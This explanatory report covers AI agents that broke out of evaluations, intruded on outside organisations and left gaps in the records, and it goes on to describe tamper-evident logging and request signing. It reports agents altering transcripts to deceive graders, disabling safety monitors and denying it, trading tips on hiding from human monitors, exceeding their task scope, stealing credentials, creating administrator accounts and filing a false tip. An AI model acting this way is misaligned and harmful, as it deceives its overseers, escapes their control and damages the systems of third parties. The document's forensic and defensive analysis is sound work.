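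MITRE's category is too narrow for agents because it covers deleting and modifying records, and an agent that opens a private account or uses an expiring mailbox does neither. It also includes purpose in the definition. The version for industrial control systems, MITRE's *Indicator Removal on Host* (2020), describes adversaries who remove indicators "in an effort to cover their tracks". One of its examples is KillDisk, malware that deletes event logs from Windows computers. That wording suits a catalogue of adversaries, whose hostile purpose nobody doubts. Applying the same label to an agent's behaviour implies that the agent meant to hide its actions, which the evidence may not show.

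### Asymmetric's findings on the open web

Most of the public evidence about missing records outside OpenAI's own systems comes from a 48-hour investigation by Asymmetric. Majid and colleagues used only public data to trace agents to 55 organisations' websites. The agents' own tools gave them limited access to the web, so they had outside services open pages for them and read the results in those services' records. Many of these records were public and searchable, which let the investigators reconstruct so much so quickly.

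From 14 June, agents opened private accounts on urlquery, which limited what outsiders could see of their browsing, according to The Indian Express (2026). They also created temporary mailboxes, which could receive the verification messages needed to register for other services. The Straits Times reports that one of the mailboxes deleted itself after 48 hours, but Digi24's *Raport alarmant*, a Romanian version of the same AFP story, implies that all of them did.

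Agents also passed some results through a push-notification service, where messages expire after 12 hours by default. The investigators saw evidence that data had moved this way, but by the time they looked there was no public record of its contents.

Majid and colleagues wrote that some of the agents' tactics "left records erased or inaccessible", but did not attribute a motive. Digi24 also quotes the firm as saying it could not tell from the evidence whether the agents were trying to hide their activity. Smalley notes that Pippa Thompson, one of Asymmetric's founders, told the Financial Times only that deliberate concealment was possible.

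Some coverage was less cautious. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* opens by reporting that agents erased records and created private accounts to prevent auditors from tracing them, a finding about intent that Asymmetric did not make. A few paragraphs later, it reports that the firm could not tell whether the behaviour was intentional obfuscation or an effect of the constraints in a test exercise.

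Many of the missing records may still exist but be inaccessible. The operators of the scanning service may still hold the private reports, and the websites have their own logs. OpenAI should have the fullest record. If it kept the transcripts, they would include the text of expired messages that its agents read. Majid and colleagues asked for further investigation using sources including transcripts, tool calls and the outside services' records.

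### Tampering inside OpenAI's tests

The evidence from OpenAI's own tests is nearly the opposite of Asymmetric's. Investigators could clearly see the models' purpose in their written reasoning, but the records that mattered appear to have survived.

According to OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face, models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to convince an evaluator that they had not cheated to get an answer. Their reasoning was highly explicit about the deception. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI also found little evidence that models tried to deceive human reviewers, rather than the automated graders that score the tasks.

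Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, always on a small scale. This result and OpenAI's apparently conflicting finding can both be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one the agents altered. OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts it observed, and it cannot establish that none succeeded, because reviewers are most likely to miss the successful ones. The 7 per cent figure does not describe agents in general, since the team studied only agents that had found the message board, most of which were trying to cheat.

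Tampering aimed at a grader is still deception, but it does not show that these agents would have hidden the same conduct from a person. That distinction is less reassuring for a company whose staff read the same transcript as its graders, because a change that fooled the graders could fool the staff too.

CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that, in two internal coding jobs in early October, OpenAI's agents switched off or weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour and alert human overseers. One of the agents then denied having done so. In MITRE's terms, this is closer to Defense Impairment than to Indicator Removal, because disabling a monitor prevents some records from being created. OpenAI said it was still trying to determine whether the models had followed their instructions too zealously or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

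### Did the agents cover their tracks?

Saying that agents covered their tracks implies that records are gone or unreachable, that the agents' choices caused this, and that they made those choices to avoid discovery. The evidence usually supports some of these claims without settling the others.

| Evidence | Records gone or unreachable? | Caused by the agents' choices? | Chosen to avoid discovery? |
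|---|---|---|---|
| Private accounts on the scanning service | Unreachable for the public | Yes | Possible, not established |
| Mailbox that expired after 48 hours | Probably gone | Yes, in using the mailbox | Possible, not established |
| Notifications that expire after 12 hours | Gone from the service by default | Yes, in using the service | Possible, not established |
| DSEWiki page of 21 June | Deleted, but a copy survives | No, an administrator deleted it | No |
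| Advice on hiding from monitors, posted on DSEWiki | No | Not applicable | Supports a general interest in hiding |
| Tampering attempts in OpenAI's tests | No, according to OpenAI | Agents tried | Yes, from automated graders |
| Altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated | Altered in places | Yes | Yes, from the scorer they expected |
| Public activity edited in AISI's test | Altered | Yes | Yes, according to a legal commentary |
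| Monitors switched off at OpenAI | Some monitoring did not run | Yes | Not established |

The DSEWiki page shows how the second premise can fail. On 21 June, an agent calling itself ResearchHelperY posted a request on the wiki for Australian prescription figures and ways to retrieve them. The page is gone, and Majid and colleagues, who used a preserved copy, report that an administrator deleted it. An investigator who blamed the agents for every missing wiki page would have wrongly attributed this deletion to them.

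The premise can also hold in a weak sense. An agent that uses a notification service chooses the channel, but the 12-hour limit was the service's default. Choosing a service for convenience is different from choosing it because it deletes messages. The same question arises about the mailbox, since disposable mailboxes generally expire whether or not the user wants them to.

The agents' use of private accounts, disposable mailboxes and expiring messages is some evidence of deliberate concealment. All three reduce what an outsider can find, and a fraud investigator would be suspicious of a person who used them all. The private accounts are the most suspicious, because agents had been using the same scanning service publicly and had no confidential data to protect. Models from the same company had also tried to hide cheating in the company's own tests.

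Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found agents had used the wiki to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. This is the best evidence that at least some agents were concerned about discovery by people, but it seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that agents made little effort to evade human reviewers. The two findings may concern different models or periods. Sharing tips on hiding also does not show that the agents hid anything, and nothing links the tips to the private accounts.

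The innocent explanation is that the agents had limited tools. An agent that can fetch pages but cannot run a full browser has to find a service that will run one for it. Some services require an account, an account requires an email address, and a disposable mailbox is the easiest address for an agent to get. Scanning accounts also offered extra features. According to The Indian Express, the agents may have used the notification service because their available tools could not download the data directly. If this explanation is right, the three suspicious choices all follow from one limitation, and an investigator who treats them as three independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

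The agents also chose channels that keep records for a long time. The Indian Express lists the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, among the services they used, and records in a Portuguese web archive exposed the probe of the US Department of Education. ResearchHelperY's request appeared on an open wiki a week after agents had begun creating private accounts. About half of the agents' accounts on that wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. If the agents had a policy of leaving no trace, they followed it poorly.

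That argument has limits. Agents that wanted to escape their own operator's monitoring might not have minded strangers reading a little-used German wiki, so the public records they left are not evidence against an intention to hide from OpenAI. The agents may also have had different aims. Hundreds of them tried different services, especially between 16 and 21 June, when they changed tools and tactics within days. One may have picked a private account to avoid being seen while another picked it for the features. Agents that try many services will sometimes use one that deletes its records, even if they have no wish to hide, and those cases make the news.

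Asymmetric's evidence therefore supports the claim that the agents worked partly through channels that left outsiders with incomplete records. AISI's case comes closest to supporting all three premises, but the account of the agent's purpose comes from a legal commentary. The agent's reasoning at the time would be better evidence of that purpose.

The Asymmetric team thinks access to OpenAI's reasoning traces could help settle whether the agents on the open web meant to cover their tracks. It probably would, since the models in OpenAI's tests wrote openly about deceiving the grader. A trace that stated the motive would be strong evidence, but a trace without one would be weaker evidence of innocence, because a model may not write down everything that influences its choice. When OpenAI investigated the disabled monitors, it was studying its own agents on its own systems and still could not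 explain what they had done.

An experiment could provide better evidence than old transcripts. OpenAI could give the same models the same research tasks and offer two equally convenient services, one that keeps its records and one that deletes them. If the agents chose the deleting service no more often than the other, the explanation based on limited tools would be much better supported. A marked preference for deletion would be hard to explain by convenience. However, the models might behave differently if they recognised that they were being tested for hiding things.

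## Why missing records are a security problem

The owner of a system that an agent has entered may have only hours to decide which machines to shut down, which credentials to replace and whom to warn. Logs are the main evidence for those decisions, so a missing entry does the same harm whether an agent deleted it to hide something, a service discarded it on schedule or nobody had switched logging on. Finding out why an agent chose a service that deletes its records could take months, so the owner may have to act without knowing the reason.

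### What investigators need records for

Missing log entries can keep an intrusion from being detected. Hugging Face's monitoring software gathers signals from across its systems and uses a language model to pick out the suspicious ones. According to Hugging Face, correlating these signals exposed the July intrusion. An entry that looks harmless by itself can complete such a pattern, so without it the software may not raise an alarm.

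The owner then has to find out how far the intruder got, which is harder when records are missing. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over its record of the attack to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days. Gaps are especially harmful when there are decoys, because investigators will protect the wrong things if the entries for the decoys survive and those for the real damage don't.

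Removing an intruder means finding every account, key and program it could use to return. OpenAI notes that the agents that retook its package server on 19 July did not need to leave software behind. They had a signing key and could make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. Responders with a record of who had read the key would know to replace it. Without that record, they have to replace every secret the intruder could have reached, which can be a long list. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems. Some were credentials for its security monitoring tool, so investigators have a reason to check the monitoring records too.

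Identifying an attacker usually requires records from several organisations, because the attacker's traffic reaches the victim from the last machine it used. At Hugging Face, that machine was the Modal customer's. A victim with only its own incomplete log may never find out whom to contact.

Owners also need records to tell affected people what happened. An owner that can't establish which files an intruder opened must warn either everyone who might be affected or nobody. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data, so it advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. That was sensible, but a general warning is easy to ignore. The company could later say that the agents had opened five customer datasets, which is far more useful to the people concerned.

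To hold someone to account, a court or regulator needs to know what people decided as well as what the agent did. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who objected to describing the agents as acting alone: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." An agent's transcript won't show who made that decision or why. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, which are likely to record such decisions.

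### What a clean log is worth

Investigators often report that they found no evidence that an intruder read sensitive data. The value of that finding depends on how much of the log they had.

Suppose a company discovers that an agent used a valid key to enter a server that holds customer records. Before opening the log, its investigators estimate a 20 per cent chance that the agent read the records. Even a complete log would miss such a read 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because some program on the server can open files without logging each one. The log never shows a read that did not happen. The investigators search the log and find no record of a read.

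If 100 companies were in this position and the agent had read the records at 20 of them, investigators with complete logs would find 19 of those reads and miss one. They would find nothing at 81 companies, that is, the 80 where the agent didn't read the records and the one where they missed the read. A clean search therefore lowers the chance of a read from 20 per cent to 1 in 81, or about 1.2 per cent.

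If 70 per cent of the relevant entries are missing at random, investigators find a read only when the log would have caught it and the entry has survived. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5 per cent, so they find about 6 of the 20 reads and miss about 14. Around 94 companies find nothing, but the agent read the records at about 14 of them. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance that a company's records were read only from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent.

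| Share of relevant records missing | Chance that the log would show a read | Chance of a read after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 7.7% |
| 70% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

Losing less than a third of the records makes an undiscovered read more than six times as likely, yet companies in every row could truthfully say they had found no evidence of a read. If companies had to warn their customers whenever the chance was above 5 per cent, those with complete logs would not need to. If 70 per cent of the records were missing, all 94 companies would send warnings, and 80 of those would be false alarms.

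The example assumes that the missing entries are a random sample, which is often too optimistic. If the missing entries are exactly those that would have shown the read, the surviving 30 per cent provide no evidence of whether it happened, and the chance that it did stays at 20 per cent.

A gap can also be evidence. Suppose that large gaps occur in 60 per cent of the incidents in which an agent read the records and in 20 per cent of the others. Among the 100 companies, 12 of the 20 whose records were read have a gap, and so do 16 of the 80 whose records were not. Searching the remaining records would still miss about 8.6 of those 12 reads. If a company has a gap and its search finds nothing, the chance that its records were read is therefore 8.6 in 24.6, or about 35 per cent. The chance was 20 per cent before the search, so these companies should be more worried after it. Such gaps can appear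 without anyone hiding anything, because a log with a fixed size discards its oldest entries to make room for new ones, and an agent that copies a whole database generates many entries.

Gaps in a log matter most when investigators already had good reason to fear a read. If they had started with an estimate of 2 per cent, a log with 70 per cent of its entries missing at random would leave them at about 1.4 per cent, and few companies would act differently on that.

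### How two companies found they had the same intruder

In the Hugging Face case, enough records survived to establish what happened. But each company held only part of the evidence, and neither made the connection until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI had the earliest warnings. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June its monitoring tool flagged the network scan, but staff let the ExploitGym run continue. OpenAI's report does not explain why. After the package server failed on 4 July, responders found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised user account. Even then, according to the report, incident response leaders did not see how significant the communication between agents was. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

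OpenAI's tools recorded the scan and people looked at it the same day, but they did not recognise it as part of something larger. More logging would not have helped much unless somebody had connected the events of May, June and July.

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days and had shut it out by 13 July. On 16 July it disclosed the breach, blaming an autonomous AI agent system. It said it did not know which model the system used, but suggested either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one. It had evidently not considered that the intrusion might have come from a laboratory's own test. The disclosure left out the technical indicators Hugging Face had extracted from its logs, as Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) points out, so other organisations could not yet search their own logs for the same intruder.

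The next day OpenAI, whose own systems had run the agents responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer came shortly after noon UTC on 19 July. It was about unusual requests from accounts linked to the package server, which OpenAI did not connect to Hugging Face at the time. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The agents that set off the alert were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and their actions had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to investigate.

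On 20 July OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials stored in the Organization 1 account. That made a connection possible but did not prove it, since stolen credentials can pass from one intruder to another. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Coincidence is unlikely to explain all three matches.

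All of these matches relied on Hugging Face's records. OpenAI could have learned from its own files that its agents held Hugging Face's keys, but it needed Hugging Face to report that an intruder had stolen those keys and used that server and that account. If Hugging Face had kept poor logs, the two companies might have had a suspicion they couldn't confirm.

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. Three days later, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and somebody had alerted the FBI. They relied on unnamed sources, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" without identifying them. OpenAI's own chronology, published in August, supports the report's main claim.

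### Intrusions that the victims never noticed

On 15 October 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents that had accessed organisations' systems without the organisations noticing. The advisory is titled *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* (CIAD-2026-0049), according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*. Several AI developers had voluntarily told the agency that their agents had exceeded the scope of their tasks during research and evaluation and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application settings, public code repositories and cloud accounts with excessive permissions.

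None of the affected organisations had detected the access. Each case came to light because the developer reviewed its own records and reported what it found. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* says that "most" of the companies were unaware, but The New Indian Express, NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* and ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), which follows the advisory closely, all report that none of them knew.

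It is striking that none of the victims detected the agents, but this can't be turned into a detection rate. CERT-In named neither the developers nor the victims, and press accounts don't give the number of either. The agency also learned of these cases from the developers, so an organisation that caught an agent and dealt with it quietly might not be included. The reports also don't make clear whether the victims had no logs or had logs that nobody read.

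The victims could easily have missed the access. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard that a valid credential sets off few alarms. Reading a file also breaks nothing. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* gives the example of a company that goes on shipping goods after someone has read its confidential bids. When nothing visibly goes wrong, the log may be the only sign of the intrusion on the victim's side.

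CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. Manifold's count of unintended incidents suggests why, with a median of 70 days between an incident's first action and its public disclosure. In at least half of those incidents, a victim that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost the entries for the first intrusion by the time it became public, although some victims probably received private notice earlier. NDTV reports that Indian organisations must already report incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, so the deadline never starts for an intrusion that the organisation doesn't notice.

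The advisory also covers criminals who use freely available agent tools to attack Indian targets for money. In one such campaign, the time between first access and final damage shrank from days to a few hours. Victims that only partly fixed their weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days. The advisory therefore recommends treating a system as compromised until it has been "forensically cleared". An organisation can hardly meet that standard without records of what the intruder touched. CERT-In also saw the research agents find the same exposed credential again and reuse it in separate operations, so a victim that does not know which credential let an agent in may block one visit and still be open to the next.

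### Can the developer's transcripts fill the gap?

In the Indian cases, the developers knew about the intrusions when the victims did not, and the developers' transcripts are usually the most detailed records. This seems somewhat reassuring for organisations with poor logs, because a victim's own records may appear unnecessary if the developer holds a full account.

However, a victim cannot read those transcripts without the operator's permission. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and gave access to Wijk and colleagues. That was unusually open, but it was OpenAI's choice. A victim with no evidence of its own can do little to check what an operator reports, and an operator that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful about what it reports.

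A company can also hold transcripts without reading them. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, it already had records of the attack. It had focused its automated monitoring of models' reasoning on agents that write code for its staff, and had given research runs less attention. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but detecting this attack is an easy test for the new system, because the company designed it knowing what it had missed.

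Outsiders have sometimes found activity that the operator overlooked. When Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced the probing of Hugging Face back to 13 May, OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's event. But researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go beyond what the company had described, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public.

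A transcript covers only what the agent sent and what came back. At Hugging Face, the agents left a program on some workers that kept collecting instructions and uploading results to a public dataset. Any result that no agent later fetched would be missing from the transcripts. The transcripts also would not show who else found the stolen material. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence team's monitoring detected two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. The team retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them, including files taken from Hugging Face with their contents largely intact. Only the hosting platform's logs could show whether malicious visitors had done the same.

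According to SC Media, even Hugging Face's detailed timeline combined the company's own logs with agent logs recovered from the outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Agents had also altered parts of some of OpenAI's transcripts, so a victim's independent log is useful for checking the transcript as well as for filling its gaps.

A victim can't rely on an AI agent's transcripts when the agent's operator is hostile, because the operator controls them and can delete them. If the model runs on the operator's own hardware, its developer never receives a copy. Investigators could read the files of the attacker who targeted Perplexity only because the attacker had left them exposed on a server. CERT-In found the criminal campaign described in its advisory through its own search for threats, rather than from an AI company's report.

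During an intrusion, the victim usually can't tell what kind of operator is behind it. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether its intruder belonged to a laboratory that would contact it within days or to a criminal who would never do so. System owners have to decide what to log long before an intrusion.

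## Keeping records that an intruder cannot quietly alter

An intruder who controls a machine can change anything stored on it, including its logs. Even a log that looks complete is therefore weak evidence unless something the intruder could not reach confirms it. At Hugging Face, agents had administrator access to several clusters within 13 hours of first running code there, so they could edit any log that those clusters' administrators could.

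*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) explains that an intruder who takes over a machine controls what it logs from then on, so only earlier entries are worth protecting. Cryptography cannot prevent anyone from deleting those entries, but it can make the deletion detectable if the machine later contacts another one that the defender trusts. The problem mostly disappears if the machine always has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can send each entry there as soon as it is written.

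### Moving records out of reach

Most servers now have such a connection, so the most useful measure is to send each log entry to a separate system immediately. Agents can do a lot during any delay. The actions that Hugging Face recovered came about every 22 seconds on average. At that rate, an intruder could rewrite the records of about 160 actions on a server that sends its log hourly, and nearly 4,000 on one that sends it nightly. The intruder can still cut the connection, but the other system will have recorded when the entries stopped.

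Every machine has to be able to reach the system that collects the logs. The same was true of OpenAI's package server, and agents used it to leave one another messages and get onto the internet. A log collector should therefore accept entries, return only a receipt, and never fetch anything at a sender's request.

The collected entries then need storage that prevents deletion. Schneier and Kelsey's paper lists writable CDs and paper printouts as options, and mentions that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked an intruder in the 1980s, had attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. Cloud storage services now offer a software lock that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Some settings let an administrator with high enough permissions lift the lock, so an intruder who took over that administrator's account could still alter or delete the records.

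The people who run the production systems should not also run the log store, and the log store should not share passwords, login systems or stored secrets with production. OpenAI's agents found credentials for the company's security monitoring tool among the secrets they read. The account a server uses to send its log should only be able to add entries, since an intruder on that server will have the account too. A small organisation with one administrator can still use separate accounts for production and the log store.

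Investigators also need the clocks on different systems to match. The PaperCut attacker entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds, so a victim's clock that ran a minute slow would have recorded its intrusion as happening before the campaign began. Servers usually get the time from a network time service, but an intruder with enough control of a server can change its clock, as an agent did in one of OpenAI's training tasks. The system that collects the logs should therefore use its own clock to record when each entry arrives. A large difference between the two times means that the sender's clock was wrong or that the entry was delayed.

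The records must also last until somebody asks for them. Anthropic took some 12 to 16 weeks to identify the earliest intrusion from its tests, so even a victim that kept logs for 90 days might have lost the relevant entries. CERT-In's 180 days would have been enough. Organisations can keep some of the most useful records, such as those of new administrator accounts, for years because there are so few of them.

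The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets widely used security standards, published its log management guide in 2006, before most of this technology existed. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) is a draft replacement, but NIST was still reviewing public comments on it as of March 2026, according to NIST's *Log Management*. The draft covers planning but not log management technology or the use of log data, so it helps more with deciding which logs to keep than with protecting them.

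NIST's advice on incident response is more recent. NIST (2025) finalised it in April and aligned it with its Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risks. Under the framework, organisations should preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data and record what their own responders do. Records of responders' actions would make clean-ups like OpenAI's in July easier to interpret.

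### A chain of hashes

Storing a copy of the log separately protects it, but an investigator may still want to check that a given copy is complete and unchanged. A hash function helps by turning a text of any length into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the commonly used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 value.

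A hash chain gives each log entry a value that depends on the entry and on everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)

Here m_i is the entry, h_(i−1) is the value stored with the previous entry, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the two pieces. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

As a toy example, suppose each entry is the number of customer files an account opened in one hour. Let H multiply the previous value by 3, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Let h_0 be 10. If the first two entries are 12 and 50, the first value is 3 × 10 + 12 = 42, and the second is 3 × 42 + 50 = 176, which becomes 76. An intruder then changes the second entry from 50 to 0 to hide the files it opened.

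| Entry | Files opened | Stored value | Value recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 50, changed to 0 | 76 | 26 |
| 3 | 7 | 35 | 85 |
| 4 | 31 | 36 | 86 |

An investigator who recalculates the chain from the beginning finds that the stored values for entries 2, 3 and 4 no longer match. To find the altered entry, the investigator can check each step separately, using the stored value before it. Entry 3 passes that check, because 3 × 76 + 7 = 235, which gives the stored 35. Only entry 2 fails, so somebody altered that entry.

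The toy function is too weak for real use because an intruder could replace the stored 76 with 26 and change the third entry from 7 to 57. Since 3 × 26 + 57 = 135, the third value would still be 35 and everything after it would match. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a replacement entry that repairs the chain in this way.

But even a chain built with SHA-256 doesn't reveal two kinds of tampering. If the intruder deletes the fourth entry and its value, the remaining three still form a valid chain. The intruder can also change an entry and recalculate the values, since the hash function is public and needs no password. For example, a log with the second entry set to 0 and the values 42, 26, 85 and 86 is consistent.

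The fix is to store the latest value and the number of entries somewhere the intruder can't reach. Suppose another system holds the note "4 entries, ending in 36". The shortened log has three entries and ends in 35, and the recalculated one ends in 86, so neither matches the note. With SHA-256 the note is only a few dozen bytes long, and an organisation can send it to several places, including an outside firm. In the 1990s the company Surety began printing such values in The New York Times, where no intruder could change them.

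An intruder can still alter entries added since the last note without detection, so a busy system should send one every few minutes. A mismatch shows only that someone changed the log, so recovering missing entries requires a second copy.

### Proving one entry among a million

To prove that the first of a million entries in a chain is genuine, the log's owner would have to hand over the other 999,999. This would be awkward for an AI developer whose logs contain other customers' work.

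A Merkle tree solves this problem. Its best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. A domain's owner can use the logs to find certificates issued without permission.

The log's operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a || b) || H(c || d)). To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies a and H(c || d). A verifier hashes the entry to get b, computes the root from these three values, and compares it with a root they already trust.

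This proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries needs 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, that proof is 640 bytes long, and a proof for a billion entries would be 960 bytes.

Certificate Transparency also has a proof that a later root extends an earlier one without changing or removing anything. Someone who kept last month's root can therefore check this month's log without rereading it. The operator could still show different roots to different people, so those who rely on the log have to compare the roots they receive.

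A developer that runs agents could use the same method for its transcripts by publishing one root each day. If it notified a victim months later, it could supply the relevant entries with 640 bytes of proof for each, and the victim could confirm that the developer had not changed them since publishing the root. The other transcripts would stay private, provided the developer added random data to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short entry and test the guess against its hash. The proof would not show whether the developer had handed over every relevant entry, which is probably what a victim would most want to know.

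### Keys that change with every entry

An intruder can recalculate an ordinary hash chain because doing so needs no secret. A secret key would prevent this, but the machine that writes the log has to hold the key, and the intruder will find it there. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine changes the key after every entry and destroys the old one:

1. The logging machine and the trusted machine share a secret starting key, A_0.
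2. For each entry, the logging machine encrypts the text and adds it to a hash chain. It then uses the current key, A_j, to compute an authentication code for the chain's latest value. Nobody without A_j can produce that code.
3. It calculates the next key as A_(j+1) = H(A_j) and permanently erases A_j.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so anyone who holds one key can work out the later keys but not the earlier ones. The trusted machine kept A_0, so it can work out all of them.

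Suppose an intruder takes over just after the machine has written entry 400 and replaced its key. The intruder finds 400 entries and the key for entry 401. It can't read or rewrite the old entries. It can delete entries 390 to 400, but it can't write a new entry 390, or a valid closing entry in its place, because both need a key that is no longer on the machine. The trusted machine will detect the gap when it next collects the log. From entry 401 onwards, the intruder can write false entries with valid codes. Entry 400 would also be exposed if the intruder arrived before the machine had replaced the key.

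This property is called forward security. It matters little for a server that sends out every entry immediately, but it protects machines that are often offline, and entries still waiting to be sent when an intruder cuts the connection. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer can adjust how often machines make contact, with more frequent contact for those more likely to be compromised. They also suggest that machines record one another's latest chain values, so that an intruder who changes one log has to change several.

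The trusted machine knows every key, so it could forge entries itself. That is tolerable inside one company but a serious weakness if the company has to convince a victim or a court. Later designs use digital signatures, which anyone can check without being able to forge them. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, developed schemes of this kind for devices with little computing power.

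### Which records help most with agents

An agent that enters with a valid credential looks like an ordinary user, so a log of only errors and failed logins often won't record what it does. Five kinds of record are especially useful, and all of them should include successful actions.

| Record | What an entry should contain | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account, program and network address; for the operator's own agents, also the task and the person responsible | The anonymous tip to the Philadelphia police |
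| Token use | A hash of the token, its owner, the address it came from and the action | The exposed credentials that agents reused in India |
| Outbound connections | Destination, amount of data and the program that connected | OpenAI's package server |
| Administrative changes | Old and new settings, and the account that changed them | The outside machine that joined Hugging Face's private network |
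| Account creation | The new account, its permissions and the account that created it | The 22 administrator accounts that agents created at OpenAI |

Records of token use are probably the most valuable for linking one organisation's evidence to another's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found. If two companies log a hash of each token, they can compare lists without sending each other working tokens. This is safe for long random tokens but not for passwords, which are often short enough to guess.

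Outbound connections matter most to the operator. An agent's transcript may be incomplete or altered, but a network device outside the sandbox can still log each outbound connection, unless the agent has taken over that device too.

### Signed requests

The record of who sent a request is the weakest of these. A program sets its own labels, like the "oai" tag on the requests to the US Department of Education, and a network address often belongs to a cloud company or, as at Hugging Face, to a machine that agents have taken over.

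In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google describe a way for agents to sign their requests, commonly called Web Bot Auth. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls. Each request then includes a signature, a list of what the signature covers, its creation and expiry times, and the address of the public key. The website fetches the key, checks the signature and logs the address as the sender's identity. An operator can change its keys and keep the same address, and therefore the same identity.

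A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. It does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the website's owner has authorised the visit. Signing therefore helps only with attribution. The lack of a signature proves nothing, since most web requests are unsigned.

The minimum signature covers only the website's domain, so anyone who sees one can reuse it for other pages on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The signature does not cover what an agent writes in a form unless the agent also signs a hash of the contents. If Claude's false tip had carried a minimum signature, the police could have traced it to Anthropic that day, but they could not have proved that the agent wrote those words.

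Signatures are also hard to check long afterwards. Operators remove old keys from their published lists, so a website that may need to check a signature ten weeks later should save the public key with the log entry. If an intruder steals a private key, the operator can only take down the matching public key and wait for websites to refresh their copies. Agents have already stolen signing keys at OpenAI and Hugging Face. An operator should therefore add signatures at a point its agents can't control, such as the server that sends out their traffic.

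The scheme is still a draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group in October 2025. At the group's meeting on 4 November, three participants wanted it to define the problem before discussing solutions, and another pointed out that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address (IETF, 2025). The current draft deals with this by tying each identity to the combination of its address and key. The group's schedule had called for a finished specification by 30 April 2026 (IETF, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*), but the group did not adopt its first official draft until 1 September.

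Rijo reports that Cloudflare already checks signatures across its network, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service already sign requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of Google-Agent's requests carry a signature. Search Engine Land reports that Google advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well.

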